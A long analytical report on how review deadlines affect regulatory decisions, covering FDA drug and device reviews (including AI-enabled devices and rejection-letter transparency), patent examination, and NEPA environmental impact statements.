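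In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), however, FDA staff, including Nardinelli, found no association between the timing of approval within the review and later boxed warnings or withdrawals. They studied 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. They suggest that reviewers could not have detected most of these problems from pre-approval data.

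The two 2017 studies are less contradictory than they look. The FDA team excluded biologics and left out safety communications, which made up nearly half of the events that Downing's team counted. It also had only 30 drugs with new boxed warnings and 11 with withdrawals, and samples that small can easily miss a doubling of the risk. Together, the studies make a moderate association more believable than the nearly sevenfold one for withdrawals.

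Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, another group that included FDA economists, compared drugs from before and after the 1992 act in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*. They found no significant difference in how often the two sets received black-box warnings. This counts against the claim that the act made new drugs more dangerous overall. It doesn't rule out harm near deadlines, because the act also paid for more reviewers, who may have made other decisions safer.

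### Rushing without a formal deadline

Reviewers also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 15 percent of the US approvals and 21 percent of the others, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across months.

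Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month and just before holidays. They surged in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe.

Official targets do not explain this pattern. They run from the date of each application, and they range from 210 days for a normal review in the European Union to 360 in Japan. The FDA counts its yearly approvals to the end of September, so if it were trying to improve its annual total, it would hurry in September. The authors think the pattern arises because officials like to finish pending work before a break.

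Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. With those controls, the US estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, while the European one was stronger. Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them. Adjusting for the size of the US market did not remove the difference.
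- Reviewers might leave the hardest cases until the end of the year. December drugs were no more novel than others and had not spent unusually long under review.
- Companies might time their weakest applications to reach a decision in December. Yet US drugs whose official deadline fell in December had no more adverse effects than others. The excess was among those the FDA actually approved that month.

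December approvals also had more reported problems in years when December's share of approvals was larger, as expected if heavier workloads lead to hastier reviews. The authors estimate that the December rush causes at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They multiply 77 December approvals by 1,200 reports per drug, take 20 percent of the result as excess and assume that 7.6 percent of the excess reports involve deaths. A report records only that someone suspected the drug, so the estimate is very rough.

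They also point out that if regulators are generally too cautious, a hurried review might do more good than harm by letting useful drugs through. Even so, it would be odd to relax the standard only in late December. One of their proposals is to hold year-end approvals for a second look in January, a short delay that would reduce the risk.

For anyone thinking of abolishing deadlines, the lesson is that bunching would probably continue. Officials would still have holidays, annual reports and full desks.

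### Patent examiners with less time

In drug review, difficult cases and hurried decisions tend to occur together. Their effects are easier to separate in patent review, because the US patent office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. Comparing each examiner before and after a promotion avoids confusing the effect of reduced review time with permanent differences in strictness between examiners.

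Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more patents after promotions that cut their time for reviewing each application. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which makes it less likely that the examiners had merely become better at recognizing good inventions.

IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that patent examiners at grade 14 of the government pay scale had a 29 percent higher grant rate than those at grade 7. The researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. The size of that effect is less certain than its direction, because a single promotion changes examination time by much less than a doubling.

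Time pressure leads patent examiners to approve applications partly because the law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who wants to refuse must find a reason. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, as Frakes and Wasserman note, and one who runs out of hours before finding a reason has little choice but to grant the patent. A drug company, by contrast, must prove that its product is safe and effective. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can say that the proof is incomplete, so time pressure there could lead to needless refusals rather than weak approvals like those at the patent office.

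### What faster approval is worth

None of these studies counts the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Suppose faster review brings a drug to patients 14 months earlier, the amount by which average review time fell between 1991 and 2001. Suppose too that rushing adds two percentage points to the chance that the drug turns out to be dangerous, and that a dangerous drug kills 1,000 people before it leaves the market. Rushing then causes 20 expected deaths. A drug that saves 100 lives a year would save about 117 in the extra 14 months, so the deadline is clearly worthwhile. But the deadline would cause more deaths than it prevents if the drug is only a slight improvement on existing treatments and saves 10 lives a year, or about 12 over the same period.

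The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 14 months, but the example shows why a higher rate of safety problems is not enough to prove that a deadline is bad policy. It also suggests that the urgency of a review should depend on the drug's expected benefit. The FDA applies this reasoning by setting a shorter deadline for priority drugs.

More staff could also bring some of the same gains in speed as deadlines, without the rush to meet them. In Harvard University's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*, Carpenter said that safety might improve if the FDA relied less on deadlines and more on steady growth in its resources, though his team was not arguing for abandoning deadlines.

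### Deadlines after the 2025 staff cuts

The FDA has recently had to meet its deadlines with fewer people. Layoffs removed nearly 20 percent of its workforce, according to Crosscheck's *Did Trump Cut Funding to the FDA?* (2026). Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026.

The FDA's punctuality barely changed in 2025. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* describes an analysis of all 53 novel drugs and biologics approved that year, which found that reviewers had met nearly all their goals. Silverman and Pham (2026), in *It's About Time*, came to the same conclusion. Across all types of drug application, the FDA met all 10 of its review goals in fiscal year 2024. Its preliminary figures for 2025 show that it met 8 of 10 and reviewed every application for a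 new molecular entity on time. The final 2025 figures will appear in the agency's report for fiscal year 2026.

An agency with too few reviewers could keep meeting its deadlines by refusing more applications. Approval rates show no sign of this so far. Of the standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024, 68 percent were approved in the first round, compared with 56 percent of those filed a year earlier. The share for priority applications barely changed, from 77 to 76 percent. But many of these decisions came before the cuts could have had much effect, so later filings will be a better test. The deadline scores also would not show whether the agency had moved people from work without deadlines.

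Under former commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA launched a pilot, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, that offered selected companies a much faster decision, in one to two months. The agency appears to have quietly paused the program since then, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

A two-month limit would force a change in almost any review that normally takes ten months, so the vouchers carried more risk of hasty decisions than the ordinary deadlines did. It is too early to look for the effect in safety records, because safety problems can take years to appear. Among the products with a safety event in the study by Downing and colleagues, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

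Congress will soon have to decide whether to keep the ordinary deadlines. The current fee program expires on September 30, 2027 (Akin, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*). The FDA has already published proposed goals for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 (RAPS, *PDUFA VIII*).

### The drugs that never appear in the data

The drug studies include only drugs that the FDA approved, which is a major limitation for studying hidden vetoes. Carpenter and colleagues left out unapproved drugs because the agency did not release consistent data on them. They add that a refusal just before the deadline often sends the work back to the company, at much less risk to the FDA's reputation. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues could not observe when agencies rejected drugs.

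Suppose 70 good applications reach month ten of a ten-month review. Reviewers are satisfied with 30 and would need two more months to be sure about the other 40. They could approve all 70, which would produce a large peak in month ten and perhaps more safety problems later. Or they could approve 30 and send 40 back with questions. If 30 of those 40 eventually win approval and the companies behind the other 10 run out of money, a researcher with approval data would see 30 approvals at the deadline and 30 later ones, but not the 10 applications that were never approved.

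Sending applications back would also make approvals near the deadline look safer, because reviewers would have approved only the clearest cases. Several studies found a higher rate of problems among these approvals, which suggests that reviewers approved at least some drugs too soon. An agency could also be sending other applications back, but the rate of problems doesn't measure how many.

The 1997 change in the deadline could provide a stronger test of the safety findings. The excess of safety problems should have moved with the approvals from month 12 to month 10 if rushing causes harm, and moved less if difficult drugs explain it. But withdrawals are so rare that splitting them by month and period would leave only a handful in each group. The test would also cover only drugs that reached the market. To count the sound products that the FDA sent back because of a deadline, researchers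 need the refused applications and the FDA's letters explaining its decisions.

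## What FDA application records show about incomplete files

For most of the FDA's history, outsiders could read few of the letters it sent when it turned back a drug application. Three studies by FDA staff give the fullest account of these letters. The staff had access that no outside researcher had, but they were classifying their own employer's reasons.

### How a drug application loses time

The FDA has 60 days to decide whether a new drug application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency refuses to file the application and does not begin the review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the standard ten-month clock starts after those 60 days, so even a smooth review takes about a year from submission.

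The FDA rarely refuses to file an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,475 applications for drugs or for new uses of approved drugs that the agency received from 2008 through 2017. The agency refused to file 98 of them, or 4 percent.

Companies resubmitted 53 of those 98 applications, after a median of 182 days. By July 2019 the FDA had approved 38 of the 53, a median of 784 days after the original submission. Companies formally withdrew six applications without resubmitting them. Another 37 had been neither resubmitted nor formally withdrawn, a median of more than six years after the first letter. The FDA never refused those 37 on their merits, so they may be cases of a hidden veto, though many may simply have been poor drugs.

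Once a review is under way, the FDA may add the three-month extension for substantial new data, which it calls a major amendment.

If the FDA finishes a review and will not approve the application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter. The letter lists the deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them, according to the agency's public database, *Complete Response Letters*. This ends the review cycle, and no clock runs until the company resubmits. The FDA then classifies the resubmission and aims to decide within two months for minor changes, such as revised labeling or a routine safety update (Class 1), and within six months for anything larger (Class 2).

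These rules can give the same work very different due dates. Suppose that in month nine of a ten-month review, the reviewers want a new analysis of the trial data, which the company can produce almost at once.

| How the FDA handles the new analysis | Decision due |
|---|---|
| Reviews it within the original period | Month 10 |
| Treats it as a major amendment | Month 13 |
| Sends a complete response letter in month 10, and treats an immediate answer as Class 1 | Month 12 |
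| Sends the same letter, and treats the answer as Class 2 | Month 16 |

The agency can meet its goal in all four cases.

The FDA often sends more than one complete response letter for the same application. *An Evaluation of US Food and Drug Administration's Program* covers 260 applications to register HIV drugs for use in poorer countries. The FDA sent at least one complete response letter for 95 of them, a second for 42 and a third for 20. The chance of a letter was therefore 37 percent in the first round, at least 44 percent after one letter and at least 48 percent after two. Companies with the weakest factories or documents probably made up a growing share of the remaining applicants. Manufacturing and chemistry accounted for 44 percent of the problems, labeling for 23 percent and factory inspections for 20 percent.

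### Missing evidence or missing paperwork

New drugs raise harder questions, because nobody yet knows how well they work. In *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014) reviewed the 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012, excluding diagnostic products and seven applications that companies withdrew before the FDA acted.

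The FDA approved 151 of the 302 drugs, or half, on the first attempt. By June 2013 it had approved 222, or 73.5 percent. The other 71 won approval a median of 435 days after the FDA's first letter turning them down. If most of them went through the six-month review clock for resubmissions, the companies spent more than half of that time preparing their answers.

Most of the failures concerned the evidence about the drug. Among the 151 drugs that failed at first, 128 had a significant deficiency in safety, efficacy or both. Only 23 failed despite satisfactory safety and efficacy, because of manufacturing or labeling. Sacks and colleagues give enough figures to work out what happened to each group:

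| Deficiencies in the first application | Drugs | Approved by June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy only | 48 | 15 (31%) |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Both safety and efficacy | 41 | 13 (32%) |
| Neither (manufacturing or labeling) | 23 | 19 (83%) |

The last row is the closest these data come to a count of hidden vetoes. Four drugs whose safety and efficacy satisfied the FDA had still not reached the market by June 2013, about 1 percent of the 302. Even these four are doubtful examples, because manufacturing problems included high levels of bacterial toxins and faults that inspectors found in factories, which are not really paperwork problems. Labeling problems affected only six of the 23.

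Sacks and colleagues stress that many applications fail because the information is too poor to show whether the drug works, so the other 128 failures do not prove that the drugs were ineffective. In 24 cases the company had not established the right dose. In 20, the trials measured something that the FDA did not accept as a real benefit to patients, such as slower growth of a cancer without longer survival. Another 20 drugs beat a placebo but looked worse than existing treatments.

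Some of these gaps depended on the FDA's standards, so the fact that evidence was missing doesn't settle whether the demand for it was reasonable. A company that has to run another trial may lose two years and its funding. That delay protects patients if the trial shows that the drug fails, but the demand is friction if the trial only confirms what reviewers already had good reason to believe. Few people would call the delays needless for the eleven drugs that had numerically higher death rates in trials than the treatments they were compared with. The FDA approved none of those drugs during the study.

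Chahal and colleagues counted 644 separate reasons in 103 refuse-to-file letters and classed 84.5 percent as scientific or technical. The rest concerned legal requirements or how the company had organized the application. Manufacturing and chemistry made up 19 percent, and safety and efficacy together made up 30 percent.

Counting reasons can mislead, because a letter might list one fatal gap and five trivial ones. The number of letters that cited only organizational or legal problems would be more informative, but it cannot be determined from the 84.5 percent figure. Still, 45 percent of the letters cited missing efficacy information and 37 percent cited missing safety information, so a large share concerned the central questions of a drug review.

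### What companies told the public

Companies are the other possible source on why applications fail, but they have been unreliable. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, compared the FDA's letter with the company's press release for all 61 applications that first received a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. The FDA cited problems with both safety and efficacy in 48 percent of the letters, and with neither in 13 percent. The 13 percent is close to the 15 percent that Sacks and colleagues found over a longer period.

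The researchers broke the letters into 687 statements. Press releases matched 93 of them, or 14 percent, according to RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*. Press releases aren't expected to repeat every technical complaint, so the omission of major points is more serious than the low percentage. AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge* reports that the FDA cited higher death rates in seven of the letters, and only one press release mentioned them. When the FDA asked for a new clinical trial on safety or efficacy, 59 percent of the press releases disclosed it. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that companies issued no press release for 18 percent of the letters.

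Companies reveal even less about refusals to file. They disclosed 16 of the 103 letters that Chahal and colleagues studied, and released none in full. A company's complaint that paperwork delayed its drug is therefore weak evidence until others can read the letter.

In July 2025, the FDA began publishing many more of these letters, starting with more than 200 for applications submitted between 2020 and 2024. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* analyzed 202 of them and found quality or manufacturing problems in 74 percent, which seems to contradict the FDA studies. But Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, points out that every letter in this first batch was for a product that the FDA later approved.

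That selection favors manufacturing problems, because companies can usually fix them. In the data from Sacks and colleagues, safety and efficacy were satisfactory for 27 percent of the failed drugs that eventually won approval, but only 5 percent of those that did not. Pharma Manufacturing also used a broader definition, counting any letter that raised a quality problem, while Sacks and colleagues counted manufacturing problems only when safety and efficacy were satisfactory.

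Even so, factory problems may have become more important. Citeline's *Facility Deficiencies Drive Rising CRL Rates For CDER Biologics* describes an FDA analysis of ten years of biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms. Inspection problems were the fastest-growing factor in the rise in complete response letters. Some of these problems arise at contract factories, which make products for several companies. A company with a good drug and a complete application may therefore have to wait while another firm repairs its factory. The delay is useful if the fault could contaminate the drug, but the applicant can do little to shorten it.

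In September 2025 the FDA added 89 letters for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly. These letters are more useful for finding hidden vetoes because they include products that never reached the market. Publication stopped in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reports that publication resumed on July 10 with 14 more. The FDA has proposed a rule to give the policy a firmer legal basis and has asked Congress for explicit authority. It had released 458 letters by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026).

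The published rejection letters let researchers check a company's account against the FDA's. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, one interviewee recalled a case in which the letter and meeting minutes made the real reasons for a rejection clear, but investors never learned them. She had not yet seen a formal study of whether publishing the letters has made companies more candid.

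A complete response letter still gives only the FDA's reasons, with commercial secrets blacked out. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a proposal for fixed publication dates and short neutral summaries. The proposal is partly modeled on the European Medicines Agency, which usually publishes an assessment when an application fails or the company withdraws it.

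### Medical devices and the acceptance check

The device records cover far more applications than the drug studies, and they span a change in how the FDA screens them. Before October 1, 2023, the first day of fiscal year 2024, FDA staff checked most incoming 510(k)s against an acceptance checklist. Since then, manufacturers have had to use an electronic template that prompts them for each required item, and the FDA runs a simpler technical screening to see whether they have filled it in properly.

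FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) follows each year's submissions up to June 30, 2026:

| 510(k)s by year of submission | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the first completeness check | 20.5% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Average agency days to decision | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Average applicant days to decision | 66.4 | 68.9 | 65.7 |
| Average total days to decision | 141.5 | 143.6 | 141.2 |
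| Withdrawn or closed after acceptance | 11.4% | 12.3% | 10.0% |

The failure rate at the first check fell by almost three quarters in a year, so most of the earlier failures must have been ones that a better form or a less demanding check could prevent. Withdrawals and closures rose by only about one percentage point and then fell, far less than expected if the old checklist had been keeping out hopeless applications. The time applicants spent answering questions barely changed, although reviewers might have lengthened holds if they had been using the checklist to gain time. The 2025 figures may still worsen a little, because 98 of that year's submissions had no decision yet.

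Under the old checklist, the share of submissions turned back at the first check also varied widely between FDA offices. In fiscal year 2023, it was 44 percent in the office for eye, breathing, ear, nose, throat and dental devices and 8 percent in the radiology office. Manufacturers in one field may prepare better files, or the two offices may have interpreted the same rules differently. Under the template, the first office's rate fell to 10 percent and radiology's to 3 percent.

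Later in the review, holds for additional information account for the difference between the FDA's review time and total time. At least 60 percent of the fiscal year 2025 510(k)s that had received a decision spent time on hold, and a fifth were on hold for 150 days or more. As in the previous year, the FDA decided nearly all of these 510(k)s (98 percent) within 90 days, not counting time on hold.

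Reviewers often use nearly all the time their goals allow. At least 40 percent of first substantive contacts, which were due by day 60, came on days 57 to 60, and at least 40 percent of final decisions came on days 85 to 90.

By September 2025, the FDA had results for 15 of its device review goals for fiscal year 2024, and it had missed only the one for total time on 510(k)s. Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a consultancy's comparison of the current and next fee agreements, lists a stricter target of 112 days for fiscal year 2025, well below the average of 141 so far. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the draft of the next agreement would return the target to 128 days in 2028 and lower it to 112 again by 2032.

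The average total time for recent submissions is misleadingly low because it includes only those already decided, and the quickest reviews finish first. For 510(k)s from fiscal year 2026, the average was 87 days at the end of June, when the FDA had decided only 964 of the 2,454 it had accepted.

### Devices that use AI

The US government has reviewed AI-enabled medical devices before sale for longer than any other AI product. The first reached the market in 1995. By September 2026, the FDA's list contained 1,614 authorized devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026), so the list leaves out many hospital and insurance tools.

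About 96 percent of the devices on the list in July 2025 had come through the 510(k) process, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Most of the rest used De Novo review, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk devices. A few went through premarket approval, the most demanding route.

Two studies measured how long the reviews took:

| Median days to authorization | 952 AI devices, 1995 to 2024 | 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 |
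|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 134 | 151 |
| De Novo | 264 | 372 |
| Premarket approval | 349 | Not given |

The first column comes from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* and the second from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The devices in the second study took from 23 to 887 days.

The median of 151 days for AI devices is close to the median for all 510(k)s submitted in fiscal year 2024, which was between 101 and 158 days based on the FDA's percentiles. AI devices may have taken somewhat longer, but the two sets of figures group devices by different dates, so a small difference means little. Both AI studies also leave out devices that were never authorized, which may have waited longest.

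Radiology devices, the largest group in the 2024 study, had a median of 146 days. In the FDA's radiology office, which also reviews products without AI, average total time rose from 135 days for 2023 submissions to 150 for 2025 submissions, with increases in both agency time and applicant time. At least 80 percent of the 2025 submissions that have been decided spent eight days or more with the applicant, so the office routinely asks questions, even though it rarely sends a file back at the first check.

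Developers of medical AI software may want to change it every few months. If each important change needs a new 510(k), the version in hospitals can fall well behind the version in the laboratory. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans. As *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* explains, these plans let a manufacturer specify updates in advance and make them without a new submission. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI software in 2024.

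The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and describes in it the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what the benefits and risks would be. For a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, provided that each version detects at least 95 percent of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release only the updates that pass. A version that also looks for tumors would be a new use outside the plan, so the manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA.

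Suppose the company makes three retrained versions that would each have needed a separate 510(k), with an average wait of 141 days. The plan removes 423 days of waiting in total, although the company could have kept selling the old version during that time. In return, the company must predict its changes accurately and convince reviewers that its tests are adequate before running them. The FDA does not check each result before release, so a badly chosen test could let through several poor versions instead of one. The plan saves the most time when updates are frequent and similar.

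This long record contains little evidence about chatbots and other generative systems. The Medical Futurist found no authorized device that uses generative AI or a large language model. In a discussion paper, the FDA has asked how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Does anyone leave files incomplete on purpose?

The records contain some signs that drug companies file before they are ready. In 27 of the 103 refuse-to-file letters, the FDA said the company had not followed advice the agency gave before submission. Nine of the 27 cases concerned the design of clinical trials, and seven concerned chemistry or manufacturing.

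A company that ignores the FDA's advice isn't necessarily trying to gain time. Its trials are over by the time it files, and running a better one could take years. It may file because it thinks the FDA is wrong, or because it can't fund another trial and hopes the existing evidence will be enough. Either would be a gamble on weak evidence. A refused application also gains no review time.

Attracting investors could be a better motive for filing an incomplete application. Chahal and colleagues cite an estimate that companies announce 88 percent of their new drug submissions, yet companies disclosed only 16 percent of refusals to file. A company that badly needs good news could announce a premature submission and keep quiet about the refusal. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with companies filing in good faith and then hiding an embarrassing refusal they didn't expect.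 Evidence of intent would have to come from internal emails or board papers.

European records are similarly suggestive. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* examined 47 applications that failed at the European Medicines Agency between 2021 and 2025. Their reviews took much longer than the standard timetable, mostly because of clock stops (pauses in the review), and premature submission was one problem with the withdrawn applications. Some companies may have filed early and used the pauses to finish their work, while others may have been trying to rescue drugs whose trials had gone badly.

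Device makers often use almost all of the 180 days allowed for answering the FDA. Of the De Novo requests from fiscal year 2025 that had an outcome, at least 40 percent were with the applicant for between 166 and 181 days. Some of those applicants never sent a full answer, and the FDA closed their files when time ran out. Others may have needed six months to run a test or paced their work to the deadline, much as reviewers do.

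There is less evidence that the FDA itself calls applications incomplete to gain time. The best direct test would be to review the applications it had called incomplete. Four companies forced such a review by "filing over protest", which obliges the FDA to review an application it has refused to file. The FDA approved none of their applications.

That result supports the agency only slightly. If half of all such applications deserved approval, four in a row would fail by chance one time in 16, and if a quarter deserved it, about one time in three. The evidence is also weaker because the same agency judged the applications both times.

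The FDA's separate goal of contacting applicants by day 60 could explain why device questions cluster just before then, even if reviewers have no wish to delay. A question on day 58 still leaves 32 days on the clock, so a reviewer who asked questions only to avoid missing the final deadline would have more reason to ask them around day 85.

Neither Chahal and colleagues nor Sacks and colleagues compared letters from busy and quiet periods, which would show whether reviewers become stricter about the same gap when they are short of time. Researchers could also use the published letters to check what changed between the first and second attempts for drugs approved on the second. If the company had added a trial, repaired a factory or found a safer dose, the first letter served a purpose. If the FDA approved the drug a year later on essentially the same evidence, reviewers would have to explain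 the delay.

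## How long environmental reviews take, and why

Unlike drug review, environmental review in the United States cannot end in a refusal. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. After the study, NEPA lets the agency go ahead, however bad the effects. To refuse a project, the agency needs authority from another law. NEPA itself can stop a project only through delay, cost or a court order to study more.

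The act applies when a federal agency builds, funds or approves something, such as a highway, a pipeline or a solar farm on public land. Agencies review these actions at three levels. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that normally have no significant effect, and takes days or weeks. An environmental assessment covers actions whose effects the agency expects to be minor or cannot yet judge. Actions likely to have significant effects need an environmental impact statement.

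To prepare an impact statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent, then a draft for public comment, and then a final statement that responds to the comments. It announces its choice in a record of decision.

Only about 1 percent of reviews reach the stage of an impact statement. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), an analysis for the Clean Air Task Force, a nonprofit that promotes low-carbon energy, found that agencies had used categorical exclusions for 91 percent of nearly 32,000 energy-related reviews. But many exclusions cover administrative tasks or research grants, while one impact statement may determine whether a billion-dollar project goes ahead.

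### Years and pages

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, covers 1,276 completed environmental impact statements in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020). They took an average of 4.5 years from notice to decision, with a median of 3.5. A quarter took less than 2.2 years and a quarter took more than six. A few very long reviews raise the average, including one that took 21 years and another that took 25.

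The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) shows faster reviews. Its headline figures stop at the final statement rather than the decision, so they look shorter than the older ones even where nothing has changed. The report also gives figures that allow a fair comparison:

| Years per impact statement | 2010–2018 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
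| Notice to decision, mean | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Notice to decision, median | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Notice to final statement, median | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The median time to a decision fell by 29 percent and the mean by 16 percent, so typical reviews sped up more than the slowest ones. The median time from notice to final statement was 2.2 years for statements issued in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019, which was a slow year. The drop from 2010 was only 20 percent.

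Impact statements are also long. According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fact Sheet* (2020), final statements from 2013 to 2018 had a median of 447 pages and a mean of 661, and their appendices averaged another 1,042. Federal rules had recommended no more than 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Only 7 percent of the statements were within 150 pages, and 27 percent were within 300. Between draft and final versions, the average main text grew by 15 percent and the average appendices by 78 percent.

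Unlike the FDA's device records, the environmental data do not separate the agency's time from the applicant's. Agencies have not consistently recorded when work on a statement stopped or who caused the pause. If a developer loses its financing in the second year of a review and finds new money in the fourth, the time in between counts as part of the review. The Council also left out statements that agencies had withdrawn or cancelled, so a review that ended when the developer gave up after six years does not raise the average.

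### Why agencies study so much

Fear of lawsuits is one explanation for these long reviews. NEPA does not mention court review, but in 1971 federal judges began to enforce its procedures in detail. If a court finds a study inadequate, it can block the project until the agency fixes the study.

*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) describes how this encourages long documents. Judges usually defer to an agency's conclusions about effects it has studied, but defer much less when it has left out effects or alternatives. Opponents therefore search for omissions and raise them in their comments, and the agency adds more analysis to protect itself, which practitioners call "litigation-proofing". The early statements were much shorter. Of 423 that state highway departments drafted in the summer of 1971, most had fewer than 15 pages.

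Suppose an agency has covered every topic but one, which would take a month to study. If it leaves that topic out, it has a 5 percent chance of losing a lawsuit that would cause a two-year delay, so the expected delay is 1.2 months. The agency will save time on average by studying the topic, even if no possible result would change its decision.

Studying twenty such topics takes 20 months. If the risks are independent and a defeat in court delays the project by two years however many gaps the judge finds, leaving out all twenty would delay it by only about 15 months on average. But the agency would then have a 64 percent chance of losing in court, and few officials would want to explain taking that risk.

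Two older studies that Bennon and Wilson cite suggest that officials respond to conflict. One found that the Army Corps of Engineers spent more than twice as much effort on statements for controversial projects as for uncontroversial ones. In the other, a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of litigation above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed a full statement. Controversial projects may also do more harm, so the extra effort is not necessarily wasted.

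### Which projects end up in court

Bennon and Wilson followed 355 energy and transport projects that completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018. They found lawsuits against 100 projects (28 percent), and 89 of those 100 faced at least one NEPA claim. By the fall of 2022, 47 percent of all the projects were operating, 24 percent were under construction, 16 percent were still in planning, and sponsors had cancelled 14 percent.

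The projects with the longest reviews were not the ones that opponents challenged most often:

| Type of project (number) | Average review | Faced a lawsuit | Cancelled by 2022 | Still in planning or construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar (22) | 2.4 years | 64% | 32% | 9% |
| Wind (13) | 3.6 years | 38% | 31% | 15% |
| Highway improvement (71) | 7.1 years | 20% | 14% | 46% |
| New highway (31) | 9.6 years | 26% | 6% | 65% |

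Bennon and Wilson suggest that much of this pattern comes from whether a project is privately or publicly funded. Private investors lose money while a solar farm waits, so they may prefer to finish the study quickly and risk a lawsuit. A highway department spends public funds and can keep revising its study to avoid being sued. Light rail fits the pattern less well, since its reviews averaged 5.1 years and half of the 16 projects still faced lawsuits.

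Projects that faced lawsuits were also more likely to be canceled. That doesn't prove the lawsuits caused the cancellations, because a project with weak finances or fierce local opposition is more likely both to attract a lawsuit and to fail. Longer reviews were associated with more cancellations too, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for projects still awaiting a final decision when the data ended.

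Other researchers call NEPA lawsuits rare. Ruple and Race estimated in 2020 that opponents challenged about one NEPA decision in 450. Bennon and Wilson's higher figure can also be right, because they counted only large projects with full environmental impact statements, while Ruple and Race counted every level of review, including the huge number of categorical exclusions. The higher figure is therefore more relevant to someone planning a pipeline than the lower one, which describes the risk for a typical federal action.

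### The Supreme Court asks judges to defer

In May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court tried to reduce the pressure on agencies to study everything. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*, explains that the justices voted 8–0 to reverse a ruling that had blocked an 88-mile freight railway meant to carry crude oil from Utah. The lower court had wanted more study of the drilling and refining the railway might encourage.

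The Supreme Court called NEPA a "purely procedural statute" and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what to study. *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, adds that a court does not always have to cancel an approval while the agency fixes a flaw in its study.

Both parts of the ruling weaken the case for litigation-proofing. In the earlier example, if the chance of losing over the omitted topic fell from 5 percent to 2 percent, the expected delay from leaving it out would be about half a month, less than the month the agency would save by skipping the study. If the agency could also keep its approval after losing, the delay from a loss would be shorter than two years.

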